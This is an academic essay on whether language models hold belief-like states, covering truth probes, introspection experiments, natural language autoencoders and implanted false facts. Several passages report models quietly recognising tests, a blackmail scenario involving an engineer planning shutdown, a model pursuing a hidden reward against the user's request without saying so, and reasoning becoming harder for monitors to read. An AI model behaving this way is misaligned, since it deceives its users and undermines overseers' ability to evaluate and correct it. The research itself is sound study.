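Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using labels. They took pairs of a statement and its negation, and searched for a direction that gave the two members probabilities adding up to one. They also penalised giving both members a probability near one half, since that would satisfy the rule without distinguishing the statement from its negation. But properties other than truth also fit these conditions. For example, exactly one member of each pair tends to be what most people would say.

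### Four conditions on a belief-like representation

These failures led the same two philosophers to ask what a candidate would have to do before it deserved to be called belief-like. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions:

- **Accuracy.** Where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, the representation should mostly be right.
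- **Coherence.** It should treat related statements consistently. If it marks a statement as true, it should mark the negation as false.
- **Uniformity.** It should work in the same way across subjects, so that a direction found with statements about cities also works for statements about chemistry.
- **Use.** The model's behaviour should depend on it.

Herrmann and Levinstein hold that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own. The probes that failed on negation were accurate on their training statements, and a work of fiction can be coherent. Uniformity comes in degrees, and it is useful because researchers could use a uniform representation to read beliefs in areas where they have no labels. If a model had one representation for cities and another for chemistry, Herrmann and Levinstein would say that it has beliefs in some sense but no single internal representation of them.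 *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes their question as a search for the features that make a candidate state a belief.

None of the conditions requires the model to report the state. Coherence and uniformity resemble Stich's inferential integration but are weaker, because a representation could assign the right values to a claim and to everything that follows from it without taking part in any inference from one to the other.

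The character count shows that, of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, coherence is the one that involves propositional structure. The count is fairly accurate, and the model uses it. It is also uniform to a limited extent, since it works for text on any subject and for many line widths. But coherence does not apply to it, because a count of 42 has no negation. A count of 42 excludes a count of 43, but the model would need some further state to represent that the line does *not* hold 42 characters.

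Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions together. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the main activations of several language models and on the outputs of single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. To test use, Mendozza and Søgaard pushed the activations along the direction that a probe had found, which reliably changed what the models did afterwards. Coherence was moderate, judged by whether the probes' probabilities were consistent and whether a probe trained on one dataset worked on another. Uniformity depended on the training data, since probes trained on varied statements found directions that were consistent across subjects.

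Single heads gave especially encouraging results. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on accounts such as minimal functionalism, which define belief by its causal role and demand little else. The results make a good case for belief if one accepts such an account. They are less helpful for Burge's question, because the models did least well on coherence, the condition that depends most on propositional structure. Moderate coherence does not rule out belief, but one would also expect it from a signal that tracks how plausible a sentence sounds.

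### What the labels put in

A more general objection to all these probes is that the direction they find may reflect the experimenter's categories more than the model's. The experimenter decides which statements to label as true, and training then searches thousands of dimensions for a direction that reproduces those labels.

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) trained probes to read how deeply brackets are nested in computer code from language model activations. The probes were right at least 99 percent of the time on the text used to train them, but only 53 to 57 percent of the time on new text. Guessing would have been right about 9 percent of the time, so the activations did contain some information about depth. But the probes probably relied heavily on which bracket character was present, a shortcut that happened to fit the training text.

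Testing a probe on new text catches this kind of error. Researchers can also train a second probe on shuffled labels. If the second probe does equally well, the first probe's success shows only how flexible probes are. Neither check shows that the model uses the information, as the case of the two Pythia models illustrates, so researchers have to intervene on the model to test that.

Interventions need their own controls. Dawlah and colleagues fitted a direction to the difference between doing an action and undergoing it, then pushed the models' activations along it. This changed whom the models named as the one who had acted. But pushes of equal strength in other directions, including one fitted to a person who did not appear in the sentence, changed how the models connected people with roles at least as much. Without this comparison, they might have concluded that they had found the state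 that assigns roles.

A successful intervention can also mislead. Todd and colleagues cite evidence that replacing part of an activation may work through a route the model does not normally use, or may produce a combination of numbers that never occurs in ordinary operation. The experiment would then show how to control the model, but not how it usually reaches its answers. This concern applies less to the erasure experiments when erasing random dimensions does no harm, as with the coil in Llama. However, the erased dimensions could also contain other information the task needs.

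The line-breaking study answers the objection better than most because its evidence does not depend on one probe. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress with probes at first, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They found the count only after a method that uses no labels had picked out the features, and then traced it from token lengths to the line break. They also used the mechanism to find strings that would disrupt it. No one has yet given a comparable account, for any truth probe, of where its direction comes from and how later parts of the model use it.

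Even a complete account of that kind would not settle what the state represents. Suppose that pushing an activation in the "true" direction makes a model accept a statement, repeat it and act on it. The state then helps cause the model's behaviour and is not an artefact of the researchers' labels. But a state that represented *widely accepted* or *likely to satisfy the user* would have many of the same effects as one that represented *true*, at least on the statements researchers usually test. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need statements that have some of these properties but not others, such as a popular misconception that the model can show to be false. If the push makes the model repeat the misconception but does not affect its calculations that rely on the correct fact, the direction probably represents what to say rather than what is true.

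## What models can report about their own states

When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, it describes the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the model's computation and found that it had instead used two paths through the network. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. The model's account probably came from the many human explanations of addition in its training text.

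The model gives the correct sum of 36 and 59 but misreports how it got the answer. The intermediate states, roughly *near 92* and *ends in 5*, look subdoxastic in Stich's sense, since they help produce the answer but do not appear in the model's account of the process. A report is introspective only if the internal state itself causes it. Asking the model whether 36 + 59 ends in 5 would therefore not settle whether it can introspect on that state, since it could answer correctly by doing the sum again.

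Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald faced the same problem with grammar in 2025 and found a way round it. A language model gives every sentence a probability, so researchers can measure how strongly it prefers "The keys to the cabinet are here" to the same sentence with "is":

Δ = log P(grammatical sentence) − log P(ungrammatical sentence).

Researchers can compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, or ask the model which sentence is better. Across 21 open models, both methods mostly gave the right verdict. If a model had private access to its own probabilities, its answers should predict the difference between its own probabilities for the two sentences better than they predict the same difference in a very similar model. Song, Hu and Mahowald found no such advantage. Stich assumed that a speaker's stored rules cause the speaker's verdicts on sentences. That causal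 link is unproven for the models, since their answers and probabilities may agree only because both came from the same kind of training text.

### Models that predict or describe themselves

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. They trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether it would choose a short-term or a long-term option, and trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own answers better than the second model did. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this result requires more than an outsider's information, but point out that the model could be simulating its own processing. Similarly, you can find out whether a joke will make you laugh by telling it to yourself,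 without knowing anything about your sense of humour.

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models can report habits that their training data never described. They trained GPT-4o on multiple-choice decisions in which the right answer was always the riskier one, and kept words like "risk" out of the examples. The trained model then described its attitude to risk as bold. They trained another model to write code with security holes, and it described its code as insecure.

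Here the model states a proposition about itself, although the tendency it reports was spread over many training examples and need not have been propositional. Training may have strengthened a general representation of boldness, which then affected both the model's choices and the words it used to describe itself. The report would then have the right sort of cause, but the model would not have had to examine anything to produce it.

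Singh and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to weigh the features of a classification problem according to randomly generated weights. The models then reported those weights accurately, which is harder to explain by good guessing because common sense can't predict random weights. The experiment resembles the study in which people reported how much size and traffic mattered to them in a home, except that the people could watch themselves choose. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have stored these facts about themselves during training and looked them up later, without monitoring any decision as it happened.

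### Inserting a concept

A trained habit lasts as long as the model's weights do. To test whether a model can report a temporary state, Lindsey created one artificially. Lindsey first recorded how a model's activations change when a text involves a certain concept, such as writing in capital letters. Lindsey then added that change to the activations in an unrelated conversation, told the model that researchers might insert a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. When Lindsey inserted the capital-letters concept, the model reported something related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

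Anthropic published these experiments in October 2025 as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the inserted concept in about 20 percent of trials under the best conditions, and it almost never reported a concept when Lindsey had inserted none.

Lindsey proposed four criteria for calling a report introspective:

- Accuracy: the report describes the state correctly.
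- Grounding: the report depends on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- Internality: the state affects the report from inside the model, and not by way of text that the model has already written and can read back.
- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the state as one it is in, and does not turn it straight into words.

If someone inserts the concept *bread* into a model and it outputs "bread", the output is accurate and depends on the inserted state through an internal route. Metacognitive representation would require something closer to *I am thinking about bread*. That is a complete proposition, but the state it describes could be a single concept, so even a perfect report in this experiment would not show that the reported state was a belief.

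*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* tested models on a task that is hard to pass by luck or by always saying yes. The researchers labelled ten tokens in a text, inserted a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the disturbed token. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not work out the answer from its own earlier output. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 percent of the time. On concepts selected because the models located them well, Qwen3-4B found the right position in an average of 54 percent of trials, Llama-3.1-8B in 44 percent and Gemma-3-12B in 66 percent.

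When nothing was inserted, the models correctly answered "none" in 89, 63 and 88 percent of trials. Llama did so in only 13 percent when the labels were digits in shuffled order, so its reports of a disturbance were weak evidence in that version of the task. Two controls support the main result. When the researchers wrote the concept's name into the text instead of inserting the concept, the models rarely identified its position. When the insertion was a random disturbance of the same size, they did worse than chance.

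The researchers then found which attention heads produced the reports. Thirty-two "gate heads" in the middle layers affect whether the model reports a disturbance, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the position. Resetting the gate heads to their undisturbed values suppressed the reports, even when the router heads still supplied a location. A model can thus carry information about where a disturbance is while reporting that there was none.

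Signal detection theory similarly separates sensitivity from willingness to say yes. The finding also provides a concrete case for Stich's exception for blocked beliefs, because the information has a route to the answer that the researchers can block. The information may still not amount to a belief, since a location could be just a magnitude.

### Noticing that something is odd

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states beyond what the input alone provides. The other is second-order computation, meaning that the report comes from a representation *of* the state, not just from the state itself. The second condition matters because everything a language model does depends on its activations. For example, a model uses an internal representation of sentiment to judge that a film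 review is positive, but people don't ordinarily call that introspection.

Lindsey's experiment meets the condition of privileged access because the inserted concept is not in the text. But something was unusual only on the trials where researchers had altered the model's activations, so a correct answer could not show whether the model had detected the alteration or only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody altered the activations. Four open models often classified these as insertions, even when the instructions asked them to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude model that Lindsey used.

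A program could do well in the original experiment by printing "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of its activations passed a threshold. It would detect many insertions by a direct causal route without monitoring its states in any interesting sense. Lederman and Mahowald argued in 2026 that models' reports are rather like this, because a model may detect that something happened but fail to identify the inserted concept. Earlier yes-or-no versions of the experiment also had a cruder flaw. According to *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Hahami and colleagues showed in 2025 that insertions partly just made models more likely to say yes to anything, although a harder version with ten sentences survived this objection.

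*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* holds that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection rather than an alternative to it. By its criteria, a model that detects an internally caused change has introspective access if the report is grounded and internal and does not translate the change directly into an answer. The two sides agree on most of the facts but differ over what a model's report has to be about.

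If a state represents what training gave it the function of tracking, then the state behind these reports is unlikely to mean *researchers have altered my activations*, because ordinary training never rewards a model for detecting insertions. It more plausibly means *something is unusual*. On that reading, the models that mistook a strange prompt for an insertion had an accurate internal signal but described it incorrectly. Their reports were propositional, but the signal could have been as simple as a single quantity that rises when something is unusual.

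### Answers that were already in the question

Other experiments fail the condition of privileged access outright. In 2025 Ji-An and colleagues had models read short descriptions of actions, some of them immoral, such as a parent telling a crying baby that they hated her. They measured each model's activations along a chosen direction and used the result to sort the sentences into two groups. After seeing examples with their group labels, the models could label new sentences. This appeared to show that the models had access to their activations, because the labels were based on them.

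Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a direction unrelated to right and wrong, which they got by shuffling the labels before training the probe. A model that could read its own activations should have handled this direction too, but accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. When the groups came from the main directions of variation in the activations, a linear probe given only the model's initial representation of the words did as well as the model.

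Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models to report which of two competing representations, such as Paris and New York, was stronger, with three possible answers. In one comparison, Llama-3-70B was right 46 percent of the time and Gemma-3-27B 48 percent. Singh and colleagues trained a probe on only the initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and it scored 50 percent for Llama and 57 percent for Gemma. Some pairs of names evidently tend to produce a stronger conflict than others, and a model could have learned this from the examples. The experiments therefore could not have revealed whether the models had access to their own states, though the models may have had it.

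### Descriptions that fit any assistant

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether a model's answers about what it would do are specific to that model. The study used nine sets of behavioural tests and twelve model configurations from six companies. One set measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, separately for each school or university subject. The model then predicted its own rate for each subject, and Blandfort and Pawar correlated these predictions with the measured rates.

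| What the prediction was based on | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a general description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
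| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give way to users' objections 0% of the time in every subject, and predicted the same for AI assistants in general. Models' predictions also correlated with other models' behavior almost as well as with their own, with a difference in correlation of only 0.02. Frontier models were better at predicting how assistants behave, but no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

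Similarity between models does not explain why self-reports did poorly. On tests of whether a model can do a task, nearly all the reliable variation was common to the models, so self-knowledge could add little. But on some tests of models acting as agents, nearly all of it was specific to the model, and self-reports still did poorly. Asking about the model itself instead of a generic agent consistently lowered the predicted rate, by 15 percentage points, where a high rate would be harmful.

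The models' self-reports seem to draw on a shared theory of behaviour, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people's do. People described their own choices of homes and films more accurately than informed observers did, but an outside model that saw the same record of a model's past behaviour predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did.

The result can be reconciled with the findings of Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict their own behavior and asked mostly about properties of a single answer, which a model can simulate. It is much harder to simulate a rate over hundreds of cases, or the end of a long task from its opening state.

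### What a rating measures

Researchers sometimes ask a model to rate its state as a number, for example to assess whether it is doing well. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared such ratings with probes for four states, which they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They recorded 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models. After every turn, they asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9 in a side branch of the conversation. They took two probe readings, one over the reply before the question and one at the point where the answer began.

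Probe readings taken before the question explained little of the variation in the models' ratings, only 2.0 percent even in the combinations of model and state where the two were clearly related. For readings taken at the start of the answer, the figure was 13.6 percent. Over a whole conversation, the probes' measures of wellbeing, interest and focus fell while the models' ratings of them rose.

The question itself changed the state, typically moving the probe's reading about three standard deviations from where it would have been after an ordinary message. A question about the length of the last reply moved the reading just as far.

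Pushing the activations along a probe's direction changed the ratings by one or two points on average, so the ratings depend at least partly on internal states. But the rating was more closely related to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations, and larger models did no better. A model that rates its interest at 7 out of 9 has stated a proposition, but no internal state clearly corresponds to it. The model may represent only roughly how pleasant the answer should sound.

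### Which findings survive

The experiments of Ji-An and colleagues and of Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues no longer count as evidence of introspection, because the answers were in the text. Binder and colleagues' result is still evidence that models have private information, at least after training and for simple questions, but simulation can explain it. Models' reports of their trained habits are not just generic self-descriptions, because a theory of how AI assistants usually behave would not lead a model to call its own code insecure or to name randomly generated weights.

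Lindsey's main finding also holds, in a weaker form. An internal change can cause a report without passing through the text, and the task with ten positions shows that the report can contain more information than a yes. The finding doesn't establish that any model represents the change *as* a change in its own states. No experiment described here shows beyond reasonable doubt that a model meets the criterion of metacognitive representation.

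That criterion may be stricter than the question of belief requires. Singh and colleagues mention a view on which people answer "Do I believe that p?" by considering whether p. If someone asks whether you believe there is beer in the fridge, you think about the fridge, not your mind. Stich's basic test of access requires only this, so a model could pass it for a great many facts without metacognition.

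This route works only where the model can treat the content as a question about the world. The model can't use it to report how much an applicant's religion affected a loan decision, or which of two paths produced a sum, because those are facts about its own processing. The weak results on introspection matter for reports of that kind.

### Turning activations into text

A model's own answers are not the only way to put its states into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained separate networks to do the translation. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a short description. The reconstructor sees only the description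 and tries to rebuild the activation. If *h* is the activation, V(h) the description and R(V(h)) the rebuilt activation, training reduces

L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

which is the average squared distance between the original and the copy. The researchers report the result as the share of variation that the copies recover,

1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

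This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. Untrained copies of the model wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each piece of text. Later training also penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from its earlier way of writing.

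Some of the descriptions have led to discoveries that other methods confirmed. In one test, researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. A separate analysis of the model's internal features found that one for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem. This account therefore had independent support, unlike the model's story about carrying the 1.

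Other descriptions are false. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Such errors were common, and further training did not make them less common. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across several neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they have nothing comparable for checking a claim about what the model was thinking.

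By December 2026 Anthropic was using tools of this kind in monitors for its running systems. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The need for them is growing because newer models leave more of their reasoning unwritten. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

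### Signs that a model recognises a test

Developers test models in invented situations and want to know whether the models can tell. In one test, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which the model could use for blackmail. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes writes that the situation looks like a test. In one transcript, it made no such comment and declined to blackmail anyone, but the verbalizer's description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

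Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common this is. They took 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript, had the verbalizer describe the activation at each, and used another model to judge whether the description referred to a test. They marked a transcript if at least one description did. The share of marked transcripts was above 5 percent in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a share of 16 percent for a test of whether the model would do damage while writing code and 26 percent for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The share was below 1 percent in ordinary conversations.

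These percentages are not degrees of belief. If each token had an independent 0.6 percent chance of being marked, the chance of at least one mark among 50 would be

1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 0.26,

the same as the figure for SWE-bench. The marks probably cluster, so the true rate per token may be different, but the example shows how much the total depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. The measure can also miss what is in plain view. On the blackmail test it found awareness less often than the model's own writing did, and even tokens right next to a written suspicion could have descriptions with no trace of one.

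The measure works better for comparing conditions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pushed the activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the share of marked transcripts rose or fell accordingly. They also rewrote test questions to sound like requests from real users. For example, a chemistry problem with four lettered options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Across eleven sets of tests, the share of marked transcripts was the same or lower after rewriting, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

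### Whether "believes" is the right word

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe these as cases where Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being tested. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the checks don't establish that Claude believed this. Tests differ from real use in many ways, such as their artificial wording and benchmark format. A state that represented only artificiality would also be more common in tests and would weaken when someone made the questions more natural.

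Some of the descriptions that counted as awareness are claims about the situation, such as "this is a safety evaluation context". Others are only observations of a resemblance, such as "Consistent with swebench task format". A student can recognise an exam-style question in a textbook without believing that an exam is in progress. If a large part of the 26 percent for SWE-bench came from descriptions of format, the model may not have concluded anything about its own situation.

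To count as a belief, the state would also have to affect what the model does. In another experiment, the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's descriptions, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, so the state does affect the choice. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added difference may work like an extra instruction, so the state could just as easily be a representation of the task or a tendency towards certain outputs as a belief about what earns a reward.

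Silence also doesn't show that the model could not have reported its suspicion. The model states such suspicions in some transcripts of the blackmail test, so a model of this kind can put the content into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered asking a follow-up question, but noted that the model might reach the conclusion only when asked, or might lie. These silences are therefore omissions, like the unmentioned influences on loan decisions, and they don't rule the state out as a belief on Stich's test of access.

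The description "registers signs of a test" fits all the evidence so far, provided "registers" is not used in Burge's technical sense, in which the state would have no accuracy conditions. It is also a reasonable hypothesis that the model in the blackmail transcripts believes it is being tested. This hypothesis would be much stronger if the same state also led the model to conclude, for example, that the engineer does not exist and that nobody would be harmed.

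### Why a translation into words cannot show propositional structure

Šekrst and Geld mainly argue that reconstructing an activation well shows that the description contained enough information to pick that activation out, but not that the description is true of it. A library shelf mark, similarly, is enough to find a book but doesn't describe its plot. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls the ordinary starting descriptions "plausible" rather than "true" for a similar reason, since nobody has an independent record of the underlying computation.

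Similarly, a state need not have propositional structure just because a sentence can describe it. If an autoencoder were trained on a fuel gauge, its verbalizer would learn to write "the tank is half full", and its reconstructor would learn to set the needle to the middle. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the needle would still have no propositional structure. An autoencoder applied to Claude's representation of character count might likewise produce "this line is nearly full" and rebuild a point on the coil from that sentence.

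The grammar of the descriptions comes mostly from the summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, whose style lasted through all the later training. Many of the descriptions are not sentences. For example, "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions" names a format and asserts nothing. In Burge's terms it has the form *that F*, whereas "this is a safety evaluation context" has the form of a judgment. The grading counted both as signs of awareness. Neither description's grammar shows whether the state it describes has propositional structure.

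Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how much the wording matters by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor relies mainly on ordinary meaning and not on a hidden code. Nobody has reported testing whether structure matters by replacing "this is a test" with "this test", and then with "this is not a test". If the noun phrase reconstructed the activation as well as the sentence did, the verb would have contributed nothing. The description would convey a topic and not a claim if the denial worked just as well.

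A clear difference between the claim and its denial would be encouraging, but the reconstructor is a language model that reads English, and it may simply represent the two sentences differently. The verbalizer is also a full language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that it could infer things that the activation does not contain. It might receive separate traces of *test* and *blackmail* and compose the sentence that connects them. Researchers would have to intervene on the original model to find out whether it had made that connection.

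## How the evidence could be combined to tell the states apart

Five measurements, including intervening on the original model, could help tell the states apart, as long as researchers make all five on the same internal state. If a probe decodes *p* from one state but a different state causes the behaviour, neither state meets the representationalist standard that Goldstein and Levinstein describe.

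### Five measurements

Stability is the simplest thing to measure. A state is stable if it stays the same when the wording changes but the fact does not. Two quantities that Todd and colleagues calculated while training Llama's character count would measure this. The first, σ, is the typical distance between an activation and the average activation for its count. The second, r, is the typical distance between those averages and their own mean. If σ/r is small, the state depends mostly on the count and hardly at all on which words fill the line.

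Evans's generality constraint requires anything made of concepts to allow recombination. To test for this, researchers would check whether the model can use the same state to deny that the line holds 42 characters, to suppose that it does, or to think the same of another line.

Researchers would also change the state and see whether the model's conclusions change. If the state is a belief about a line of text, lowering its character count for that line from 42 to 30 should also change the model's answers about whether the line fits on a label and how many characters two such lines contain. A change in output alone is not enough to show that the state is a belief. Yetman cites Ramsey's complaint that engineers call almost any causal link between a network's input and output a representation.

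Correction by spoken evidence matters because the standard of correctness for belief is truth. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that other representational states can lack this standard. Someone who believes that a line holds 42 characters should change their mind on learning that the number is 38, while someone who merely supposes it can go on supposing it.

The remaining measurement is a direct question about the content of the state. The four kinds of state should typically give these results:

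| Measurement | Registration | Pre-conceptual state | Unreported belief | Reported belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable when only the wording changes | Sometimes | Yes, with predictable errors | Yes | Yes |
| Recombines freely | No | Only within a limited format, such as a map | Yes | Yes |
| Changing it changes conclusions | No, only a fixed response | In a few related tasks | In many unrelated tasks | In many unrelated tasks |
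| Spoken evidence corrects it | No | Rarely, even if the system's judgment changes | Yes | Yes |
| The system reports it when asked | No | Only by forming a judgment from it | No | Yes |

Real beliefs won't always fit this pattern. Lewis's three beliefs about Nassau Street failed to combine, and people keep some beliefs despite good evidence against them. These measurements alone also can't easily distinguish registration from pre-conceptual states. The salmon's response is stable in a sense, so Burge would still ask whether the best explanation of the state has to mention accuracy.

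### The line-length state

Researchers have measured how stable the character count is and part of its effect on conclusions. The published studies of line breaking do not test recombination, correction or whether the model can report the count directly.

The count is very stable. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and a linear probe on Claude 3.5 Haiku's second layer explained 98.5 percent of the variation in the true count. Another probe, choosing among 150 possible counts, was typically off by about five characters. The "@@" illusion is an exception, because the estimate changes while the line's length stays the same.

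These results cover only lines that the model reads. A harder test would compare the state that forms when the model reads a 42-character line with the one that forms when someone tells it that a line has 42 characters. Llama's countdown mechanism stores stated and inferred lengths in similar ways, so some overlap is likely.

The evidence is incomplete on whether the count affects Claude's conclusions. Replacing the count changes where Claude breaks the line, but Gurnee and colleagues did not report whether it also changes Claude's answers to questions. The "@@" illusion did affect Claude's answers about which of two lines was shorter, whichever option came first, but a separate counting process with the same weakness could explain that. To rule that out, researchers would need to replace the count inside the model without changing the text, and ask again which line is shorter.

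A test that asks a model directly for the line count should vary the true length and check that the answers follow it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested small open models on a related task, counting letters, in which guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. The Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models did little better than that. The Gemma and Qwen models nearly always gave the same number, usually 1, so they would have seemed to report the count correctly whenever the true answer was 1.

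On the evidence so far, the count could be a registration or a pre-conceptual state. Nobody has yet collected most of the results that would place it in either column for belief.

### Telling the model that its count is wrong

Researchers could test whether the "@@" illusion outlasts a correction, as the Müller-Lyer illusion does in people. They would insert "@@" into a line of 42 characters, so that the model underestimates the length, and then tell it that "@@" is ordinary text here and that the line has 42 characters. Before and after the correction, they would read the model's internal estimate from its position on the coil, ask the model for the length, and see where it breaks the line.

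Suppose the model now answers 42, but its internal estimate stays low and it still breaks the line too late. It would then resemble the viewer who knows that the lines are equal but still sees them as unequal. If the estimate also rose to 42, it would be open to correction, as beliefs usually are. If the answer stayed wrong too, the model might not have accepted the correction, and the experiment would provide little evidence about the estimate.

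The illusion will probably persist in the earliest form of the count, because a language model's layer can use earlier tokens only as processed by the layers below it. For example, in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) changed a model's activations after block 16, and the change could not reach later, unaltered tokens until block 17. Claude forms its count in the first two layers, before it has done much to work out what the correction means. Researchers should therefore also measure the later estimate of how many characters remain on the line. If that estimate ignored the correction too, its isolation would be better evidence of what kind of state it is, because the architecture does not require that isolation.

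An estimate that moves would also need interpreting. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. If φ is the probe's score for an answer, they calculated

margin = sum over questions of [φ(correct answer) − φ(wrong answer)].

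A positive margin means the probe separates the answers the right way round. When a user declared "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the margin became negative. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on examples that included opposite day, to find a direction that such conversations could not reverse.

Lampinen and colleagues then replayed a conversation in which a model talks about its own consciousness. On questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences, even the new probe's margin reversed, while its margin for basic science stayed roughly the same. A science fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. When the conversation was an argument between two models, the representations swung between the two sides. They think the model may be playing whatever role the conversation suggests rather than being persuaded.

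Instructions can also change a state without giving any evidence. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* found that Claude Opus 4.1, while writing an unrelated sentence, represented aquariums more strongly when told to think about them than when told not to. The line-length test therefore needs a version in which the model is told to imagine that the line holds 42 characters, and another in which the correction comes from an unreliable source. A belief should respond more to good evidence than to either the instruction or the unreliable correction.

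*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour changed along an S-shaped curve as the prompt included more examples, and that adding a direction to the activations shifted the curve. The paper treats both as changes to a single belief state. This suggests that researchers could lower the count by a known amount and measure how much stated evidence is needed to cancel the change. If no amount is enough, the count does not respond to what the model is told.

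### Facts implanted by training

Before relying on the table, researchers should test it on states whose content they already know. They can create such states by training a model on a false claim. *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with claims such as "cakes usually bake at 450°F" (the real figure is 350°F). It compared persuasive instructions in the prompt, direct edits to the weights, and training on 40,000 generated documents that assumed the claim was true.

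To test how the false claim affected the models' conclusions, researchers asked them to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. Models with the instructions or the documents generally applied the false claim, unless it was absurd. Edited models often picked up only one aspect of it.

Next, Slocum and colleagues challenged the models by telling each one that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, and by having another model argue against the claim over four turns. Models that had only been given instructions often abandoned the claim, but those trained on documents mostly did not. Slocum and colleagues count this resistance as a sign of deep belief, since well-established knowledge also survives a debate. But the claims were false and the objections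 were often good, so the same resistance could show that the state does not respond properly to evidence. It would help to test whether stronger evidence, such as the results of a baking trial, changes these models' answers as readily as it does on subjects where their training was not altered.

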